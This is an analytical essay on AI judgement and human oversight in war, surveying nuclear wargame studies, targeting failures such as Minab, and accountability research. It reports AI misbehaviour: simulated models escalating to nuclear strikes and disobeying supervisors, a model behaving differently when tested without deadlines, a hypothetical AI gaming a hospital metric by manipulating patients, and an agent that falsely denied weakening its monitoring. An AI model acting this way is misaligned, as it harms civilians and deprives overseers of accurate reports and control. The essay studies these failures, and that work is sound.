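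Johnson and colleagues suggest testing machines with tasks that psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Researchers would describe a family quarrel or a choice between two important values and ask the machine to explain what should happen next, and human raters would score its reasoning against fixed criteria. The scenarios would have to be new, because the published ones are in models' training data, and detailed, because wise advice depends on the specifics of a situation. Some should be about the machine's own decisions, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request.

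Such a test measures how wisely a machine writes, which may differ from how wisely it acts. Researchers could also test its actions by giving it a hundred purchases to make, some with an important fact missing from the order. If a wrong purchase costs $200 and a question to the manager costs $10, the machine should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5 percent. An overconfident machine would lose money by asking too rarely, and a timid one by asking about everything. Human buyers could take the same test. Johnson and colleagues accept that no advance test can replace real-world experience, so they want to introduce these systems slowly.

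### Models in nuclear crises

The closest tests of machine judgement under pressure are experiments in which language models play national leaders. In a well-known early one, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for invented countries, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones and rarely used nuclear weapons. The 2026 paper also describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes, and in which better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

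*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a much richer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games in pairs, as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

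At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Nearly all of this use was tactical, meaning strikes on military targets in the disputed area. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing.

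The models often described the danger accurately and then ignored it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Claude showed the awareness of its own limits that Johnson and colleagues recommend, but not the caution that ought to follow from it.

GPT-5.2 looked much safer when the game had no deadline. It used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of those games and lost every one it played against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent of its games against the other two models. Someone who tested it only without a deadline would have badly misjudged it.

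These figures don't show that the models are more reckless than people. Payne's rules rewarded gaining territory, and some of the instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Restraint lost games, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate. People also do things in strategy games that they would never do in office, and Payne didn't test human players under the same rules. Ordinary people are not very restrained in hypothetical cases either. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, most American respondents approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers.

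Lamparth's wargame did include human experts, but no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 actions and differed systematically on the rest. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the people, but their aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what the team would do.

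*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models separate multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do in an imaginary crisis. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers and making threats in 8 to 22 percent.

The two studies' results are closer than they look, because Payne's 95 percent is a share of games and Jensen's 2 percent is a share of answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions on average. If each decision had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of the games would include at least one. A chance of about 9 percent per decision would produce the 95 percent. The gap between 2 and 9 percent could come from the deadlines, the rewards for winning or an opponent who hits back.

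Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, which produced their most worrying result. On crisis questions, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of those questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A president who asked the same question twice could get very different recommendations. Jensen and colleagues have no human comparison here either, and they note that experts can disagree sharply. A staff officer could at least ask the model several times and report how much the answers vary.

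Some of the variation was more sensible. The models chose nuclear threats or strikes in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. A quarter of the sampled answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. This suggests that the models were partly working out what each government would want, though it doesn't show that they got it right. The fixed options also kept the models from giving some good answers. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it 14 times on arms control and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

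### Good at the wrong thing

One reply to the claim that machines lack judgement is that if judgement makes operations succeed, a sufficiently capable agent has a reason to acquire it. An agent that runs a shop will make more money if it understands what customers value, notices when a plan is failing and recognises the limits of its knowledge. The company that trains it will reward those abilities too. These incentives are a good reason to expect machines to improve at most of what Ramos, Hunter and Bowen call judgement.

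The reply works less well for choosing an aim. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to reduce the average wait for surgery, which is 20 weeks. The AI could cut it to 16 by scheduling the operating theatres better, or to 12 by persuading the frailest patients that surgery isn't worth the risk. The second plan requires understanding what frightens people, so a more perceptive AI would find it easier. The AI may know that the hospital would be horrified. But if the AI cares only about the average wait, 12 weeks is better than 16, and learning to care about the patients would lead it to do worse by that measure.

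The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that capable machines are likely to have bad aims.

Johnson and colleagues think wisdom might help machines pursue better aims. People disagree about values, and some of today's values may be wrong, so they would rather give machines good ways of reasoning than a fixed list of the right values. One example is a bias towards doing nothing when an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting standards. They add that people who are good at metacognition tend to care more about the common good, and that wise machines may too.

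That link might not hold outside people, and some people are exceptions to it, such as skilled fraudsters. Several theories of wisdom that Johnson and colleagues review include moral aims in the definition, so a machine with only metacognition would lack part of what those theories call wisdom. Even the bias towards doing nothing depends on values, because somebody has to choose which standards count.

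Some evidence suggests that training can give a model better aims, and that ethical reasoning can carry over into action. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, so the model seems to have gained less from practising the right answers than from learning the reasons for them. However, a model that behaves well in one set of fictional dilemmas may still behave badly under pressure, as GPT-5.2 did when Payne gave it a deadline.

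The hospital doesn't have to rely on the AI's character. It could count patients who withdraw as still waiting. Whoever writes the goal would need good judgement to think of this, but nobody would need to be at the controls. If nobody thought of it in advance, a supervisor who read the AI's messages to patients could stop the AI, though she might not want to if her bonus depended on the same average.

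## How well do people judge when a machine advises them in war?

Armies keep a person at the controls because they assume she will notice when the machine is wrong. In the best-known cases, whether she did seems to have depended more on what she could see and how long she had to look than on how wise she was. We can't tell from these cases how often people catch a machine's mistakes, because routine catches don't make the news. The evidence is also uneven. Official inquiries examined the older cases in detail, but much of what is public about the recent ones comes from unnamed officials who talked to journalists.

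### Petrov's five missiles

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who want a human in the loop for nuclear weapons are picturing someone like Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and a screen indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. The system rated the reliability of the warning as "highest". Petrov had a few minutes to decide what to report. He rang headquarters and described the warning as a malfunction. About 23 minutes later nothing had landed, and he knew he had been right.

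Petrov had information that the warning system did not use. He expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, because five missiles would only provoke a devastating reply. He had worked on the system as an engineer and knew that it was new and that the military had rushed it into service. Ground radar showed no missiles, though this was weak evidence at first because radar could not detect them until they came over the horizon. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

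Petrov said later that he had been only about half sure the alarm was false. Some invented figures suggest he could have been more confident. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the new system gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed an attack, false alarms would outnumber real ones by 100 to 1. If only one real attack in ten would start with so few missiles, the odds that the alarm was false rise to 1,000 to 1.

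It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. In 2006 the Russian government said that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the evidence of a single warning system. If so, Petrov's superiors would also have waited for radar to confirm the attack. He still made the right decision, and he spared them a frightening fifteen-minute wait.

### An airliner and two friendly jets

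On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off towards it from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly recorded that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the plane was descending towards them, and one had picked up a military code, probably from another plane on the ground. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, and his missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner.

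The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part. The crew expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to fit. The displays didn't help, because they showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Researchers later suggested another cause. The computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant plane that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have got the wrong plane's altitude.

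In this case, Aegis's data were right and people made them worse, though nobody knows what Aegis would have done alone.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence system Patriot misclassified two friendly jets as missiles, and both were shot down. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radar, and the screen showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of an American Navy jet that the system had also classified as a missile, this time a ballistic one.

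Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for that type of missile were too broad. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew knew less about nearby aircraft. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. That policy was sensible for a barrage of missiles, but Iraq fired few. Patriot engaged nine, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If it had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, about four of its 13 targets would have been friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. But Patriot seems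 to have hit all nine missiles, and a crew that waits too long to be certain may be killed.

### Trusting the machine too much

The Patriot crews showed automation bias when they accepted the software's wrong classifications. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use American air-defence incidents as one of their case studies in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. They write that this bias can lead even knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, and they recommend countering it with better training, design and procedures.

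Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias in national security. They asked a representative sample of 9,000 adults from nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some people got advice from a human analyst and others from an AI, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so. The researchers measured whether people changed their answers to match the advice.

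People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. The results also depended on how hard the task was and how the adviser was described.

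The experiment doesn't show that a one-day course on AI would make soldiers worse supervisors, because nobody assigned the participants their level of knowledge of AI, and people who know a lot about it differ from others in many ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their wrong answers harmed nobody.

In newer experiments outside the military, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A supervisor can therefore undervalue a machine's advice and still check less carefully because of it. The best policy in their experiment was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest along with the AI's predictions.

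Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Soldiers may be more prone to it than people in a study. Laurent Gisel, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross, says in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026) that people trust machines more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry, as most soldiers in combat are.

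### Twenty seconds a name

The Israeli magazine *+972*, relying on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that Israel had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did this even though an internal check had found the system was wrong about 10 percent of the time.

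The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The officers' check that a target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, because a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked would still pass it.

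The time pressure was partly a choice. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or 37 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. An army could do that, though it would have slowed the bombing considerably.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A later Bloomberg investigation counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Just Security reports that a preliminary American inquiry found American forces probably responsible and blamed old intelligence. As of late September, the military had not officially accepted responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command,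 had testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

The school building had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but recent pictures would have shown that it no longer was. A wall separated the school from the compound by 2016, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

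The American target database still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database entry. Military rules include an optional extra check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

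The role of AI is more disputed. Staff planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets and weapons. The system included Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but doesn't directly create targets.

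Unnamed officials have given different accounts of what went wrong in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that officials who spoke to Bloomberg blamed old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. The newsletter's headline is therefore an exaggeration. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that people had ignored them for "expediency".

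These accounts can all be true. Staff may have trusted the software when it offered a target and disregarded it when it displayed a warning, because only the target helped them finish the job. If so, they trusted the software selectively, depending on what was faster, and automation bias alone does not explain the failure.

The military's main reply is that people remained in charge. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Cooper said in March that "the final decision is always made by a human". Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, argues in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that people had validated the strike and that flawed intelligence was more likely to blame than AI. He is probably right about the intelligence, but then a human reviewer would have been little help, because anyone looking at a seven-year-old picture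 would also have seen a naval base.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make decisions, and that this matters more than whether the software made the mistake. Suppose one in every 1,000 entries in a target database is a former base that has become a school. A force that strikes 20 sites a day will hit such a school about once in 50 days, and may discover the error first. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that rate, a force using the same database would hit about one such school on the first day.

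The military has since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff also use more public information and must do more to update old targets before a strike. The Pentagon has therefore responded to a failure of human checking partly by automating more checks. That may well work, since a program can consistently compare every target with a public map. But Maven still can't correct the official database, and another on-screen warning will achieve little if people ignore it, as they reportedly ignored the earlier ones.

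The full investigation could settle some of this. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not publish it before the 3 November election. Egypt Independent reported that an official gave CNN another reason for the delay, saying the failures went back years and needed further examination.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, analysed the military's first experiments with Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase doesn't prove that Maven caused the harm, since the pace and location of strikes can also affect how many civilians they kill.

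### The ship with the wrong cargo

In spring 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated in the American military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. In September, CNN revealed that the report was false (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and the Special Operations Command in the Pacific didn't respond to its questions.

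*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One source said the episode "almost started a war", though it might have led only to an embarrassing search and a protest from Beijing.

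The case counts both for and against human supervision, because one person missed the mistake and others caught it. Those who caught it went back to the original material, while those who had started the operation seem to have had only the report. The report's familiar format hid where the claim came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to explain how uncertain their data are. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from.

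More readers would not have solved this, because people who read the same polished summary tend to miss the same mistakes. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common standard for catching them.

### What a supervisor needs

A supervisor needs information that does not come from the machine she is checking. Petrov had some, but the reviewers of the Minab target apparently did not. For buildings, an army can easily provide it by showing the reviewer a recent picture and asking her what the building is before she sees its database label. Even an excellent judge can't do much with an old photograph, so whether machines can judge at all matters less here.

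An army can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners check. A targeting office could add 50 known schools and clinics to a list of 1,000 proposed targets, then remove them before anyone fires. If reviewers approve 40 of the 50, they are approving targets without really checking them.

Only some wartime decisions have to be made quickly. A Patriot crew facing a real missile has very little time, so much of its judgement has to go into the software and the training beforehand. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and the hurry there came from a plan to hit 1,000 targets in a day. Commanders could have left out every target with old intelligence until someone had checked it.

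The supervisor must also be free to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. Petrov received a reprimand for failing to fill in his logbook during the alarm, while Rogers later received a medal for his service as captain of the Vincennes. Neither decision was officially about whether to trust a warning, but an ambitious officer might conclude that acting on a warning is safer for a career than doubting it. However, if the machine is usually right, a supervisor who refuses too freely will block many good decisions.

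Caseload is the easiest condition to calculate. The reporter Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that language models raised the number of targets Maven can process each day from about 1,000 to 5,000, and that the ability to cross-check those targets is eroding. The table shows how many reviewers an army would need if each worked an eight-hour shift without breaks.

| Time spent on each target | Reviewers for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers for 5,000 targets a day |
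|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 4 |
| 30 minutes | 63 | 313 |
| 4 hours | 500 | 2,500 |

Trained target reviewers are hard to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the *Los Angeles Times* that even in 2017 he could barely fill targeting jobs. A commander with 60 trained reviewers, each working eight hours a day and spending half an hour on each target, can approve at most 960 targets a day, however many the software generates.

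## Does accountability make an operation more effective?

Accountability means that someone is answerable for an outcome, can explain it and is subject to consequences for it. An army may still want this when it has too few people to check its targets. People defend accountability with two claims that need different evidence. The first is about legitimacy: someone ought to answer for harm done by a machine, even if that makes the operation slower and more expensive. The second is that operations go better when someone has to answer for them. Even if both claims are true, the answerable person could be the one who approved the machine's use months earlier rather than someone at the controls.

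### Can anyone answer for a learning machine?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could control it and predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary lift can do both. But if the lift's software rewrites its own rules as it learns from passengers, neither the maker nor the owner can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of what such machines do.

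Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He held that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, and considered three candidates. The programmers can't foresee what a weapon that learns will do, and may have warned the army about that. The commander can't control which targets it chooses. The weapon can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

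The usual reply is that an officer who launches a weapon she can't predict can be held responsible for choosing to launch it. A man who lets a tiger loose in a park doesn't know whom it will bite, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. Manufacturers can accept responsibility too, as Volvo did in 2015 when it said it would take full liability for its cars whenever they were driving themselves.

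Criminal law is harder to apply. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone flew with no link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. International criminal law requires intent connected to a specific attack, but the operators had chosen only a category of target. He doubts that courts will often convict commanders in such cases.

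This is a gap in criminal punishment more than in responsibility. A government can compensate the families, or discipline the officer who picked a petrol station with people nearby, without proving that anyone intended the deaths. Even if nobody could be held responsible, that would not show that the operation was less effective. Deciding in advance whom to prosecute could have made it more effective only if the prospect of prosecution had changed what the drone's operators did.

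### Fear of the consequences

*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione and Sanchez Miguel Castro, 2026) states that accountability has long deterred harmful actions, but offers no data. Some experiments support this claim. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave student volunteers a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. They caught more of the problems the aid missed and followed its bad advice less often.

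The kind of accountability matters, though. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 review of the research found that accountability improves people's thinking only under particular conditions. People need to know beforehand that they will have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares how they reached the decision. They also must not know what that audience wants to hear, because otherwise they tend to say it. This last condition isn't met when a reviewer knows that his commander wants 1,000 targets by evening.

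The consequences also have to be roughly in proportion to the harm. Suppose carrying out a bad action does k times as much harm as blocking a good one, and a supervisor thinks an action has a probability p of being bad. She should veto it when pk is greater than 1 − p, which means when

p > 1/(1 + k)

If allowing a bad action does 4 times as much harm as blocking a good one, a human overseer should veto anything with more than a 20 percent chance of being bad. But if her employer punishes her for bad actions as though they did 24 times as much harm, she will protect herself by vetoing anything above 4 percent, and will block many good actions. Doctors who order needless scans for fear of a lawsuit make the same calculation. If her employer complains only about delays, she will end up vetoing almost nothing.

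Fear can improve the work of anyone able to change the result. With a fast machine, those people are mostly the ones who test it, set its limits and decide where to use it. Whoever sent the drone to the petrol station could have picked an isolated fuel depot instead, and had far longer to think about it than someone watching the last seconds of the flight.

### The moral crumple zone

Punishing the person at the controls can even make a system worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its owner. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania,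 for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

In a more recent and less clear-cut case, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez had some control, since she could have braked if she had been watching. But Uber had assigned her to spend hours monitoring a car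 that seldom needed help, a job people do badly.

Blaming the operator can make a company less likely to pay for safety. Suppose better braking software costs $100,000 and would prevent an accident that has a 20 percent chance of happening and would cost $1 million. The software saves $200,000 on average, so a company that bears the whole cost of the accident will buy it. If blaming the operator spares the company three quarters of that cost, the saving falls to $50,000 and the company won't buy the software. The operator can't install it herself, however much she fears blame. Similarly, threatening a reviewer who has 20 seconds for each name on a target list doesn't give her more time to check it.

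Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company has to answer for how an approved self-driving car behaves, and the person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, so accountability doesn't depend on anyone supervising the car.

### Explaining what went wrong

Accountability can also improve later operations, because someone who has to explain a failure may discover how to prevent the next one. Aviation, which has the most experience of this, deliberately separates explanation from punishment. Under international rules, the purpose of investigating a crash is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Since 1976, American pilots have also been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, and they usually escape a penalty if the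 violation was unintentional. Explanation and consequences are both parts of accountability, but they can conflict because people who expect punishment hide evidence.

A complete machine record can be excellent evidence, and on the Vincennes the computer's record was more reliable than the crew's accounts. When investigators examine an AI agent's actions, they need a log that the agent can't edit. They shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened its monitoring.

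Failures are harder to investigate when a weapon cuts its link, because it sends back no video. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, forensic experts found that the Zaporizhzhia drone had flown without an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip, but those findings don't explain why it missed the tanks. A person at the controls would need a video link, and investigators could use the video even if she never intervened.

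Someone must then have the authority to act on the explanation. One official responsible for keeping the database accurate might have corrected the outdated entry for the school in Minab, whereas more supervisors looking at the entry would not have.

### A safety lead with nothing to lose

AI agents provide a way to study responsibility without punishment, because nobody fines or imprisons them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The researchers asked for software that caught at least 95 percent of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less.

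No software could meet both goals. The test group had 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program had to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to give up, and teams were more willing than single agents to leave sepsis patients untreated. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other capable models but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest.

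Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished software on real data, and when they found that it was missing sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had people overhear someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent reported it before it ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others could hear.

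Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways of organising the teams. In the most successful arrangements, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and free to change any file. The table shows the average improvement over an ordinary team across five models. The last column shows the share of that improvement that was associated with more testing for harm and more harm being found and fixed.

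| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The lead worked unevenly on two of the models, and only the combination of lead and specification reliably brought teams up to the standard of a single agent. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not achieve this, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Apparently, when all eight agents shared a duty, each could too easily leave it to the others. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part.

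The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement, because it relies on another AI model's reading of the transcripts and on correlations between runs. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in a second task, recommending news articles, where Mythos Preview's team was only 3 points worse than a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic.

Still, the result suggests that part of the benefit people credit to accountability comes from giving someone a clear job and the power to do it. The safety lead faced no penalty and had no human supervisor. It also wasn't accountable in the full sense, since nobody asked it to explain itself afterwards.

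Naming a lead also did not make the teams better at everything. Software that caught more sepsis treated more patients and cost more. An insurer that counts only dollars would therefore prefer the careless team, even though a hospital that counts deaths would consider the other team much better.

### Permission to operate

An operation may also need an answerable person because other people won't let it run without one. When California suspended Cruise's robotaxi permits, the state's regulator said the company had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged a pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. The regulator wanted the company to explain itself honestly, and having a safety driver in the car could not have ensured that.

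Ukraine's official position is that a human must make the final decision to strike, which requires a person close to the controls. The reported test of ten drones that chose their own targets would have broken that rule. Ukraine depends on allies for weapons and money, and NATO's principles call for clear human responsibility, so the rule may help keep their support. But an officer who answers for launching the drones could also satisfy those principles, and there is no public evidence that an ally would withdraw its help if Ukraine relied on that instead.

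### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also withhold permission. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions.

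Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting in February 2026, but said other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. Days later he declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that cuts a company off from defence contracts. Thayer (2026) gives the best version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, and also supported it in a court brief. He argues that if a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool, commanders can't be certain the tool will be available.

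The Pentagon used two laws, and the courts have disagreed. On 27 August the California court found that the designation under one law was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the restrictions on military use existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software or see directly how the military was using Claude.

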